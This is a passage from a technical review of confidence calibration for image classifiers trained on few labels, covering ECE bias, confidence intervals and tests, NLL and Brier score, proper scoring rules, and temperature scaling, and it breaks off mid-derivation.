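The connected lines did best at every size, and with 1,000 images they were slightly more accurate than 15 bins with 3,000. But a better curve doesn't guarantee a better estimate of the overall error. In one synthetic example, the connected lines were twice as close to the true curve as a binned version, but the binned version estimated the calibration error more accurately because its mistakes cancelled out. The sweep was also slightly better than the connected lines at estimating the error of the confidence itself. Averaged over the test-set sizes, it was off by 0.0051, compared with 0.0052 for the connected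 lines.

None of the methods was good at ranking six ways of correcting the confidence. The best had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the true order. The smallest test set in these experiments had 1,000 images, which is more than many few-label projects have.

### Intervals and tests

A single estimate of calibration error doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is, so it helps to report an interval. Researchers often get one by bootstrapping: they draw new test sets from the original images with replacement and recompute the error each time. But this resampling treats gaps between confidence and accuracy that arose by chance in the original test set as real.

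Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) derive a confidence interval for the squared error that doesn't need resampling in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*. For each image, they subtract the confidence from the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). They multiply these differences for every pair of distinct images in a bin and average the products. Under perfect calibration, each difference is 0 on average, so the products are too, and the upward bias disappears. The interval also accounts for the estimate varying much less when the true error is 0.

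In simulations with only 100 images, the new 90% intervals contained the true calibration error about 90% of the time. The bootstrap intervals contained it much less often when the true error was small. For a real system that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the estimated calibration error was 4.5%, with a bootstrap interval from 3.0% to 11.3% and a new interval from 0 to 8.3%. Because the bootstrap interval excludes zero, someone relying on it would have concluded that the system was miscalibrated.

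The theory requires accuracy to change smoothly with confidence. It also requires predictions to cover the whole range of confidence values, with the number of images in every bin increasing as the test set grows. Networks that are nearly always very confident may not meet this second requirement.

On CIFAR-100, Sun and colleagues estimated the calibration error of a network with temperature scaling at 5.2%, with an interval from 4.3% to 6.0%. The same design trained with a different loss had an error of 7.7%, with an interval from 6.8% to 8.4%, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Both intervals come from 10,000 test images. With 300 images and the same variability, the first interval would run from 0 to almost 9% and include the other network's estimate.

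A related approach tests only for evidence of any miscalibration. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *T-Cal*, compute a debiased squared error with 2, 4, 8 and more bins, and reject perfect calibration if any of the results is too large. They set the threshold by drawing artificial labels from the network's own probabilities, as Kull and colleagues did for the class-wise ECE. The limit on false alarms is guaranteed without any smoothness assumption.

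Whether a test can detect miscalibration depends on how smoothly accuracy varies with confidence. Lee and colleagues proved that if accuracy can vary arbitrarily fast with confidence, no test can reliably detect even a calibration error of 0.1, however many images it uses. If the rate of change is limited, the smallest detectable error in the confidence shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/5}$, where $n$ is the number of images, so halving it takes about 5.7 times as many images. For full calibration with ten classes, the exponent is −2/13 and halving the detectable error takes about 90 times as many.

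A network with a lower ECE doesn't always do better on the test. On 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, T-Cal rejected calibration for a corrected ResNet with an ECE of 0.62% but not for a corrected network of another design with an ECE of 1.13%. Failing to reject calibration doesn't prove that a network is calibrated, especially when there are few images. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 images, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably.

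Few-label studies usually need to know whether one method is better calibrated than another. Lane notes that tests for comparing two models are much less common than tests of a single model, because it is hard to work out how large a difference chance alone would produce.

### Test images and training images vary separately

All of these intervals and tests treat the network as fixed. They account for the choice of test images, but not for the choice of the ten training images per class. One set of ten cat images might cover many breeds while another shows mostly tabbies, and networks trained on the two sets can have very different true calibration errors.

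A hospital that has already trained its network mainly needs to know how much the measured calibration error varies between test sets, because it will use that particular network. Someone who claims that a method works well with ten images per class also needs to know how much the error varies between training sets, because the claim extends beyond the training sets used in the experiment.

Suppose five random training sets produce networks with true calibration errors of 0.06, 0.11, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.09. The mean is 0.096 and the standard deviation is 0.03, so the mean has a standard error of about 0.014. Adding test images would not reduce that uncertainty. A benchmark with 10,000 test images but only one training set can measure each network almost perfectly, but it gives little information about the method.

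If a researcher trains 100 networks on different draws but evaluates them all on the same 300 images, the average calibration error still includes the upward bias from the small test set, as well as the effects of any peculiarities in those images. If the images are unusually difficult, every network will look more overconfident than it is. The standard deviation across the 100 networks does not reflect these errors, because the shared images shift all the results together.

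A few-label study should therefore report both an interval over test images for each network and the spread across training draws. When it compares methods, it should use the same training draws and test images for each method and report the differences, because much of the shared variation then cancels.

### A difference of 0.02 on 300 images

Suppose a paper reports an ECE of 0.07 for one method and 0.09 for another, each measured on 300 images. With 15 bins and an accuracy near 0.8, as in the earlier example, a perfectly calibrated classifier has an expected ECE of 0.071, so a score of 0.07 is no evidence of miscalibration. If both classifiers were perfectly calibrated and each had its own test set, their scores would still differ by at least 0.02 nearly a third of the time.

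Using the same 300 images for both methods makes the comparison more precise, but less so the more often the two networks disagree. Suppose both networks are overconfident in every bin and have the same mean confidence. Each ECE then equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so the ECEs differ by 0.02 if one network classifies six more images correctly than the other. If only one of the networks is right on 40 of the images, chance alone gives the difference in ECE a standard deviation of $\sqrt{40}/300$, or 0.021.

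The difference in ECE means more when the second method changes only the confidence, as temperature scaling does. Both versions then give the same answers and so have the same accuracy. As long as both remain overconfident in every bin, the ECE falls by exactly the reduction in mean confidence, and chance variation in the labels does not affect the size of the fall. A reduction of 0.02 in ECE is then a real improvement for that network. Testing whether the method would also help a network trained on a different ten images per class requires repeated training draws.

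## Negative log-likelihood and Brier score: judging the whole prediction

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score need no bins. Each is the average of a score computed for every test image from the predicted probabilities and the true label. A small test set makes this average noisier but doesn't bias it upwards, as it does the ECE. However, neither score measures calibration alone. A network can improve on both by becoming more accurate, even if its confidence is no better calibrated.

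### A score for every image

The NLL is the cross-entropy loss from training, computed on test images instead:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_{i,y_i}$$

Here $p_{i,y_i}$ is the probability that the network gave to the true class of image $i$. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the label:

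$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{i,k} - y_{i,k})^2$$

The label $y_{i,k}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Lower is better for both scores. For the retinal photograph with probabilities of 0.665 for healthy, 0.245 for mild and 0.090 for severe disease, they are:

| True class | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Mild | 1.41 | 1.02 |
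| Severe | 2.41 | 1.33 |

The NLL depends only on the probability of the true class, while the Brier score also depends on how the network divides the remaining probability among the other classes. If the retina is healthy, putting all of the remaining 0.335 on mild disease would leave the NLL at 0.41 but raise the Brier score from 0.18 to 0.22.

Brier scores from different papers may use different scales. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) divide the sum of squared errors by the number of classes, so their scores on a ten-class dataset are a tenth of the undivided sum.

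### What one confident mistake costs

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, sort photographs into healthy and diseased, and both are right 80% of the time. When A is right, it gives the true class a probability of 0.85, and when it is wrong, 0.10. B is much more extreme, with 0.999 and 0.0005. Their NLLs are:

$$\text{A:}\quad -0.8 \ln 0.85 - 0.2 \ln 0.10 = 0.130 + 0.461 = 0.59$$
$$\text{B:}\quad -0.8 \ln 0.999 - 0.2 \ln 0.0005 = 0.001 + 1.520 = 1.52$$

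With two classes, if the true class has probability $p$, the other has $1-p$. Both are off by $1-p$, so the Brier score of an image is $2(1-p)^2$:

$$\text{A:}\quad 0.8 \times 2 \times 0.15^2 + 0.2 \times 2 \times 0.90^2 = 0.036 + 0.324 = 0.36$$
$$\text{B:}\quad 0.8 \times 2 \times 0.001^2 + 0.2 \times 2 \times 0.9995^2 = 0.000 + 0.400 = 0.40$$

A does better on both scores, but B's NLL is more than two and a half times A's, while its Brier score is only 11% higher. The gaps differ because the Brier term $2(1-p)^2$ can't exceed 2, whereas the NLL term $-\ln p$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0. If B gave the true class a probability of 0.000005 instead of 0.0005 on its wrong answers, its NLL would rise to 2.44, but its Brier score would still round to 0.40.

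This matters most on small test sets. If a network gives the true class of one image a probability of one in a million, that image alone adds 0.046 to the average NLL over 300 images, whereas no single image can add more than 0.007 to the Brier score. The NLL is therefore better for detecting mistakes made with near certainty, but its value can depend on a few images.

### Why the true probabilities score best

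Both scores are proper scoring rules, which means the expected score is best when the reported probabilities are the true ones. According to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), Winkler and Murphy used this definition in 1968.

For the NLL with two classes, the proof takes a few lines. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the photographs with a given prediction are healthy, and the network reports a probability $p$ for healthy. The expected loss and its derivative are:

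$$L(p) = -q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p), \qquad L'(p) = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

The denominator is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so the loss falls while $p$ is below $q$ and rises when $p$ is above $q$. Its only minimum is therefore at $p = q$.

For the Brier score, rearranging the expected value is enough:

$$2q(1-p)^2 + 2(1-q)p^2 = 2(p-q)^2 + 2q(1-q)$$

Only $2(p-q)^2$ depends on the report, and it is 0 exactly when $p = q$.

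Some plausible scores lack this property. Suppose each prediction is scored by $1-p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the true class and lower scores are better. If 70% of the photographs are healthy, reporting a 0.7 probability of healthy for every photograph gives an expected score of 0.42, but reporting 1 gives 0.30, so this score rewards overconfidence.

Accuracy is proper only in a weak sense. Reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected accuracy, but so does any other report with the same top class, such as 0.51 or 0.99 instead of 0.7. The NLL and the Brier score are strictly proper, because only the true probabilities achieve the best expected value. (On a finite test set, wrong probabilities can still score better by luck.)

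### Calibration and refinement

The rearranged Brier score is the sum of two terms. The term $2(p-q)^2$ measures calibration error, the gap between the reported probability and the actual frequency. The term $2q(1-q)$ measures how well the predictions separate the classes. It is 0 if all the photographs with the same prediction belong to one class and largest if they are evenly split between the two.

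Every proper score splits this way, as Bröcker showed in 2009. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, write the split as

$$\text{expected score} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(\hat{\mathbf{p}}, \mathbf{c})]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[e(\mathbf{c})]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

where $\mathbf{c}$ is the list of actual class frequencies among images with the prediction $\hat{\mathbf{p}}$. For the Brier score, $d$ is the squared distance $\sum_k (\hat{p}_k - c_k)^2$ and $e$ is $\sum_k c_k(1-c_k)$. For the NLL, $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum_k c_k \ln (c_k/\hat{p}_k)$, and $e$ is the entropy $-\sum_k c_k \ln c_k$.

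Suppose a network gives 50 photographs a probability of 0.95 for healthy, and 40 of them are healthy. It gives another 50 a probability of 0.30, and 20 of those are healthy. The actual frequencies are 0.80 and 0.40, so the scores split as follows:

| | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.0325 | 0.081 |
| Refinement | 0.4000 | 0.587 |
| Total | 0.4325 | 0.668 |

Calibration error makes up 8% of the Brier score and 12% of the NLL. Most of each score comes from how poorly the network separates healthy from diseased photographs.

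This split shows what is wrong with the useless classifier that gets a perfect ECE. If a classifier gives a probability of 0.60 for healthy on all 100 photographs, its calibration error is 0, but its refinement error is as high as it can be for this mix of photographs. Its Brier score is 0.48 and its NLL is 0.673, both worse than the network's. The two NLLs are close because the network's overconfidence raises its NLL almost as much as partly separating the classes lowers it.

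Refinement error has two sources, which Berta and colleagues call irreducible loss and grouping loss. If the ten diseased photographs among the 50 with a probability of 0.95 were so ambiguous that no classifier could recognise them, the loss would be irreducible. If a better network could tell them apart from the healthy ones, the loss would come from grouping different photographs under the same prediction. Scarce labels should mainly increase the grouping loss.

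Berta and colleagues also proved that the calibration part equals the amount by which the best possible correction of the probabilities would lower the expected score. In the example, the best correction replaces 0.95 with 0.80 and 0.30 with 0.40. This lowers the NLL from 0.668 to the refinement error of 0.587.

Calibration and refinement errors needn't improve together during training. When Berta and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the two errors reached their lowest values at different times, and stopping when the validation loss was lowest minimised neither. They recommend stopping when the validation loss after temperature scaling is lowest, which generally gave a lower final test loss on three image datasets. But they reserved 10% of large training sets for validation, and in similar experiments on tabular data the results were noisier for small datasets, so someone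 with ten images per class can't count on the same benefit.

### When NLL and ECE disagree

Suppose one two-class network always has a confidence of 0.60 and is right 60% of the time, while another always has a confidence of 0.95 and is right 90% of the time.

| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence always 0.60 | 60% | 0 | 0.67 |
| Confidence always 0.95 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The ECE again favours the weaker network, while the NLL favours the stronger one because its better refinement far outweighs its calibration error.

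ECE and NLL can also rank two equally accurate networks in opposite orders, because they weight the same gap between confidence and accuracy differently. A bin with a confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.60 has a gap of 0.05, and so does a bin with a confidence of 0.999 and an accuracy of 0.949. ECE treats these gaps equally, but in a two-class problem the calibration part of the NLL is 0.005 in the first case and 0.152 in the second, about 28 times as much. A network with a few near-certain mistakes can therefore have a good ECE and a poor NLL.

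In practice, accuracy strongly influences the NLL. Ashukha and colleagues compared many ways of combining networks and found a correlation above 0.86 between log-likelihood and accuracy. The correlation rose above 0.95 after they corrected each method's temperature. This is expected from the split into calibration error and refinement, because correcting the temperature removes much of the calibration error and leaves mostly refinement, which is closely related to accuracy.

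A drop in NLL is weak evidence of better calibration when the number of training images changes. A network trained on 100 images per class will almost always have a lower NLL than the same network trained on ten, simply because it is right more often. A drop in NLL is stronger evidence when the predicted classes stay the same, as they do under temperature scaling.

### Comparing models at their best temperatures

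An uncorrected network divides its logits by a temperature of 1, which may be far from the best value for new images. Ashukha and colleagues argue that log-likelihoods at unsuitable temperatures can rank methods arbitrarily. They therefore compare each method's log-likelihood only at its best temperature, and call this the calibrated log-likelihood.

Classifiers A and B show how much this can change. The best temperature is about 1.6 for A and 5.5 for B.

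| | True class when right | True class when wrong | NLL at temperature 1 | NLL at best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.85 → 0.75 | 0.10 → 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Classifier B | 0.999 → 0.78 | 0.0005 → 0.20 | 1.52 | 0.52 |

B's NLL was much worse than A's before the correction, but is slightly better after it. B's main problem was its large logits, which a single scaling factor can shrink.

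Ashukha and colleagues found such a reversal on ImageNet. They tested deep ensembles, which average the predicted probabilities of several separately trained networks, and gave each network a different random crop of the image. Without a temperature correction, cropping made the NLL worse. With the correction, cropping improved the NLL of an ensemble of 50 networks from 0.788 to 0.739, and the share of wrong answers fell from 20.6% to 19.4%. With only five networks, however, cropping made the NLL worse even at the best temperature, raising it from 0.823 to 0.855.

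Finding the best temperature requires a calibration set, but holding out training images for it would make the network hard to compare with others trained on the full set. Ashukha and colleagues instead split the test set randomly into two halves. They fit the temperature on one half and compute the score on the other, then swap the halves. They do this for five random splits and average the results to reduce the noise from any one split.

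The procedure never scores an image with a temperature fitted to that image, so it doesn't reward overfitting. But it uses many labels. On CIFAR-10, each half of the test set has 5,000 images, while a network trained on ten images per class has seen only 100. The calibrated log-likelihood would therefore describe a network whose temperature was fitted to 50 times as many labelled images as its weights were. A clinic with 200 labelled scans couldn't set aside that many for the temperature.

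A more general objection is that the calibrated log-likelihood describes a network together with its correction, so it doesn't show how the network behaves without one. A hospital that installed B uncorrected would see a confidence of 0.9995 on every wrong answer, however good B's calibrated score was. Ashukha and colleagues themselves note that ensembles can be highly miscalibrated by default and still give better predictions than other methods after calibration.

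The comparison can also remove the advantage a method is meant to offer. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, is supposed to give sensible confidence without a calibration set. When Ashukha and colleagues corrected every method's temperature, much of the difference between ordinary networks and methods of this kind disappeared. That is a good reason to use the ordinary network if a calibration set is available, but the uncorrected scores are the relevant ones if it isn't.

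Reporting the NLL with and without a temperature correction is useful to both readers. The difference shows how much the correction lowers the NLL, which is 0.04 for A and 1.00 for B.

### Calibration errors from proper scores

The calibration part of a proper score can also be used as a measure on its own. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, call this a proper calibration error. The version from the Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies, and the version from the NLL is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, state that the squared distance ranges from 0 to 2 and the divergence from 0 to infinity.

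The calibration errors based on negative log-likelihood and the Brier score are 0 only under full calibration, when the whole list of probabilities is right. Gruber and Buettner proved that with ten classes, the ECE and the class-wise error can be 0 while the square root of the Brier-based error is at least 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.41.

Like full calibration, these errors are hard to measure because so few test images share a prediction. Gruber and Buettner point out that the Brier score is an upper limit on its calibration part and is easy to estimate. The limit is close to the calibration part for very accurate networks, but is not very informative for weak ones. In the example with 100 photographs, the Brier score is 0.4325, while the calibration error is 0.0325.

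Popordanoska and colleagues estimate the actual class frequencies by averaging the labels of test images, giving the most weight to those with the most similar predictions. They use these frequencies to estimate the calibration part of any proper score, and prove that the bias of this estimate eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ test images, so doubling a large test set roughly halves it. The proof doesn't guarantee a small bias on a few hundred images.

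In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) estimate the distance indirectly. They fit a correction to four fifths of the test images, measure how much the correction improves the score on the remaining fifth, and repeat this until each fifth has been held out once. An imperfect correction removes only part of the calibration error, so the estimate is too low on average.

They tested this on 344 classifiers for tabular data, using simulated labels so that the true error was known. For two classes, the typical estimate recovered 84% of the average absolute gap, but only 37% of the Brier-based error. With more classes, the figures were 72% and 30%. The correction only has to move each probability in the right direction to get the absolute gap right, but it must also move it by the right amount to get the squared error right. An estimator that averages the labels of similar predictions was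 instead too high in 99% of the trials with more than two classes.

### Measuring the gain from recalibration

The improvement in a proper calibration error is much easier to measure than the error itself. Temperature scaling never turns two different predictions into the same one, so the groups of images that share a prediction stay the same. The actual class frequencies in each group, and therefore the refinement error, also stay the same. Gruber and Buettner proved that any change in the expected Brier score then equals the change in its calibration part, and the same holds for the NLL. A researcher can therefore measure the improvement by subtracting the score after temperature scaling from the score before it.

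Subtracting two ECEs is much less reliable. Gruber and Buettner took published outputs of networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, corrected them with temperature scaling and two methods that are more flexible, and varied only the number of test images. The common estimators, including the ECE, estimated the improvement in calibration less accurately as the test set shrank. The estimated gains were generally smaller on smaller test sets, and were sometimes negative, which would mean that the correction had made calibration worse. The square root of the Brier score gave a stable estimate at every size. These experiments date from 2022 and also appear in Gruber's doctoral thesis, *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2024), defended in 2025.

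The cause is the upward bias that Roelofs and colleagues found to be largest near perfect calibration. It grows when a correction succeeds, and so hides part of the gain. The size of the effect follows from the earlier approximation with 15 equally filled bins and an accuracy near 0.8. Suppose confidence is 0.10 too high in every bin and the correction removes the whole gap:

| Test images | Expected ECE before | Expected ECE after | Apparent gain |
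|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 300 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The true gain is 0.10 in every row. With 150 images, the ECE would show less than a third of it.

The difference in a proper score has no such bias, but it still varies by chance. The best temperature lowers classifier A's NLL by 0.70 on each wrong answer and raises it by 0.13 on each right one. On 150 test images, the average gain of 0.04 has a standard error of 0.03, so it could easily be due to chance. B's gain of 1.00 has a standard error of 0.20, so 150 images are enough to show that the correction helps.

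## Plain softmax: why it becomes overconfident and what one temperature repairs

The simplest source of confidence is the softmax output of a single trained network. When labels are few, this confidence is usually too high, because training keeps enlarging the logits even after the network classifies every training image correctly. Dividing the logits by one fitted number, the temperature, corrects much of this overconfidence. However, fitting the temperature requires labelled images held out from the same small supply used for training.

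### Why the logits keep growing

A network with many more weights than training images can fit almost any labels. Ten classes with ten images each make 100 training images, each with 3,072 pixel values. Even a linear classifier then has 3,072 weights per class and only 100 images to fit. Unless some images are exact weighted sums of others, it can reproduce every label, including wrong ones.

Once a model classifies every training image correctly, multiplying all its logits by a number above 1 still lowers the loss, as doubling them did in the retinal example. A larger multiplier always lowers it further, so no finite multiplier is best. Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, point out that the same multiplication also pushes confidence towards 1 on new images. It raises the probability of the class with the largest logit, whether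 or not that class is correct, so confidence rises while accuracy does not change.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) derived how fast this happens for linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. If some linear classifier gets all the training images right, ordinary gradient descent makes the weights grow in proportion to $\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps, while the training loss shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The direction of the weights, which determines the predicted classes, converges.

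Suppose there are two classes, and a new image lies half as far from the boundary between them as the nearest training images do. Leaving out the terms that stop growing, the formula gives:

| Training steps | Confidence on the nearest training images | Confidence on the new image | Loss on the new image if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 2.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.990 | 4.62 |
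| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 0.999 | 6.91 |

From each row to the next, the training loss falls by a factor of about 100, while the loss on a misclassified new image rises by more than 2.

The theorem covers deep networks only in a restricted setting, but Guo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27%, but its probabilities got worse, as shown by a rising NLL on test images. They also found that increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well beyond the strength that gave the best accuracy.

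Training without stopping does more harm when labels are noisy. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied a two-class linear model with noisy labels and at least as many input features as training examples. They proved that training to convergence makes the expected loss on new examples infinite, and that the gap between predicted and true probabilities never closes. If training stops at the right moment, the gap shrinks to 0 as the training set grows. But their stopping rule depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the result shows that a good stopping time exists without giving a way to find it.

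### When every confidence reaches 1

Suppose a network trained on few labels is wrong on 40% of new images, and training has pushed all its confidences to 1. Every image falls in the top bin, where the mean confidence is 1 and the accuracy is 0.6, so the ECE is

$$|0.6 - 1| = 0.4,$$

which is exactly the test error. A network with 5% error would end up with an ECE of 0.05 by the same route. Label scarcity therefore matters even if it has no effect on the final confidence, because it raises the error that the confidence fails to reflect. (The NLL is infinite in both cases, since the true class of every misclassified image has a probability of 0.)

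Real networks usually stop short of this limit. Zhao and colleagues cut half the classes of CIFAR-100 from 500 training images to about 50 and left the others alone:

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with about 50 training images | 0.396 | 0.728 | 0.332 |
| Classes with all their training images | 0.841 | 0.909 | 0.068 |

Confidence was 0.18 lower for the small classes, but accuracy was 0.45 lower. This fits the explanation suggested earlier for Valdenegro-Toro's networks, whose confidence fell and calibration error rose as training images became scarcer. Having some small classes isn't quite the same as having a small dataset, since the network could mistake images from the small classes for the large ones, which had more training images. But when Zhao and colleagues shrank all the classes together, overconfidence again increased as accuracy fell.

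They also constructed a simple case to show how this can happen, in which one image in 2,000 is of a rare kind. A training set of 100 images has about a 5% chance of including the rare kind, and a set of 5,000 has a 92% chance. A linear classifier trained long enough on either set assigns nearly 100% confidence to its prediction for every image, but a classifier trained without the rare kind gets it wrong. This lowers accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, so the example explains the mechanism better than it explains gaps as large as 0.33.

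### The calibration generalization gap

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, split the ECE on test images into two parts:

$$\text{test ECE} \le \text{training ECE} + |\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}|$$

The second part is the calibration generalization gap, which in their experiments was never larger than the ordinary generalization gap, the difference between test error and training error. The training ECE stayed close to 0 throughout training, even while the networks still misclassified many training images. A network with 24% error on test images and 22% on training images should therefore have a test ECE of no more than about 0.02.

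Both findings are empirical, and Carrell and colleagues say that neither holds universally. Part of the second follows from arithmetic. If a network makes no training errors and is overconfident in every bin, its test ECE is mean confidence minus accuracy. Confidence can't exceed 1, so the ECE can't exceed the test error. The bound is more informative earlier in training, when training and test error are both high but close together.

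The main experiments used images of cars and trucks from CIFAR-5m, a collection of synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. A small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) was trained on fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 of these images, with 100 passes over each set. Final test ECE rose almost linearly with final test error, and a ten-class version gave a similar pattern.

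During a single training run with 10,000 images, the network's answers improved, but its confidence rose much more. After 608 weight updates, the network was well calibrated, with test ECE below 0.05, although test error was above 20%. By update 992, most of the confidences were 0.9 or higher. By update 4,032, training error and training ECE were near 0, and test ECE was close to test error.

Carrell and colleagues also trained a network on new images in every pass, so it couldn't memorise a small set. Its test ECE stayed at or below 0.05 over a wide range of test errors, so high error alone doesn't make a network overconfident. Scarce labels harm calibration mainly because the network sees the same few images repeatedly until it fits them perfectly, while its error on other images remains high. The smallest set still had roughly 250 images per class, and the networks trained without augmentation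 (random crops, flips and similar changes to the images). Augmentation would have made memorising harder.

In other settings too, a network can be well calibrated on its training images but poorly calibrated on test images. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with several optimizers, the rules that turn derivatives into weight changes. With the Muon optimizer, training ECE fell almost to 0 while test ECE remained high.

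They explain this through the margin $m$, the logit of the true class minus the largest other logit. For $K$ classes, they prove that the ECE is at most $K-1$ times the average of $e^{-m}$. Once every training image is classified correctly, all the training margins are positive, and further training drives their average of $e^{-m}$ towards 0. A misclassified test image has a negative margin. If the margin is −5, the image's term in the test average is $e^5 \approx 148$, and a few such images make the bound useless. Training doesn't correct these margins because it never uses the test images.

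In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 over 200 passes through the training set. ECE on held-out images was lowest at pass 60 and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. A vision transformer on CIFAR-100 also had its lowest ECE early on. Stopping too early can also hurt, since the ResNet's ECE was higher at pass 40 than at pass 60 or 200. Choosing when to stop therefore requires held-out labels. Both 2026 studies used full-sized training sets, so they support the mechanism but don't measure how strong it is when labels are few.

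### Dividing by a temperature

Early stopping prevents some of the overconfidence but can give up late gains in accuracy, such as the two percentage points in the CIFAR-100 experiment. Temperature scaling lets training run its course and corrects the confidence afterwards:

1. Set aside some labelled images as a calibration set.
2. Train the network on the rest, then freeze its weights.
3. Compute the logits of every calibration image.
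4. Find the temperature $T > 0$ that gives the lowest NLL on the calibration images when it divides all the logits.
5. Divide the logits of every new image by this $T$ before applying the softmax.

The corrected probability of class $k$ is

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 changes nothing, a higher one lowers the confidence, and a lower one raises it. In the retinal example, doubling the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 raised the confidence from 0.665 to 0.867. A temperature of 2 brings it back to 0.665.

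Dividing the logits by a positive temperature $T$ can't change the predicted class. If $z_a > z_b$, then $z_a/T > z_b/T$. The exponential function preserves that order, and both classes share the same denominator, so $q_a > q_b$. Each image's class ranking therefore stays the same, and so does the accuracy.

With more than two classes, temperature scaling can slightly change how images are ordered by confidence. Logits of 2.3, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.83, and logits of 1.5, 0 and −10 give 0.82. At a temperature of 4, the first falls to 0.47 and the second only to 0.57, because the second image has only one plausible alternative to the top class. In practice, such swaps do little to improve how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as Rabanser and Papernot's results showed.

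Finding $T$ is easy. Writing $\beta = 1/T$, the derivative of the NLL on $n$ calibration images is

$$\frac{d\,\text{NLL}}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_{i,k}\,z_{i,k} - z_{i,y_i}\right)$$

The inner sum is the average logit the true class would have if the probabilities were right, and $z_{i,y_i}$ is the logit it actually has. For an overconfident network, the inner sum is typically larger, so the derivative is positive and the fit lowers $\beta$, which raises $T$. The second derivative is never negative, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum. According to Guo and colleagues, ten steps of a standard solver are enough and take a fraction of a second.

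The effect can be large. The ECE of their 110-layer ResNet fell from 4.6% to 0.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, although they had 5,000 calibration images for each dataset.

### How much of the damage it repairs

Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020) tested temperature scaling in *Small Data, Big Decisions*. They trained large networks on ImageNet, CIFAR-10, MNIST and a similar set of handwritten characters, using subsets that ranged from a few images per class to the full dataset.

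On small ImageNet subsets, a 101-layer ResNet could classify every training image correctly within a few thousand steps. After that, its cross-entropy on held-out images became much worse, while its error on them stayed roughly flat. Bornschein and colleagues concluded that further training did little harm to the class boundaries and mainly made the network too confident.

They fitted the temperature during training, alternating ordinary training steps with small adjustments of $T$ on the calibration images. With the temperature applied, the held-out cross-entropy no longer rose steeply and was about as stable as the error. Performance on new images still often worsened slightly around the time the network finished fitting its training images, so early stopping could still help.

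They measured cross-entropy rather than ECE, but the result is still good evidence of better calibration. Temperature scaling leaves the refinement error unchanged, so any fall in expected cross-entropy must come from the calibration error.

One reason for the stability is that fitting the temperature limits how high the NLL can get. As $T$ grows, every class probability approaches $1/K$ and the NLL approaches $\ln K$, or 2.30 for ten classes. The NLL at the best temperature can't exceed that limit on the calibration images, whereas the uncorrected NLL has no upper limit. On the smallest training sets, the average NLL was close to $\ln K$. A temperature can remove the false confidence of a network that has learned almost nothing without making the network useful.

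Bornschein and colleagues normally set aside a tenth of the available images for calibration. Their smallest ImageNet subsets had only about 2.3 training images per class, but because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, they still had around 250 images for fitting the temperature. In a ten-class problem with equally few images per class, the same split would leave two or three.

### Twenty images for one number

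If a clinic has 200 labelled scans and uses the same 90/10 split, it trains on 180 and fits the temperature on 20. A simple two-class case shows how far 20 images go. Suppose the network always has a confidence of 0.99, but is right on only 80% of new images. The best temperature is then the one that makes the confidence equal to the accuracy on the calibration set. The logits differ by $\ln 99 = 4.6$, so if that accuracy is $a$, the solution is

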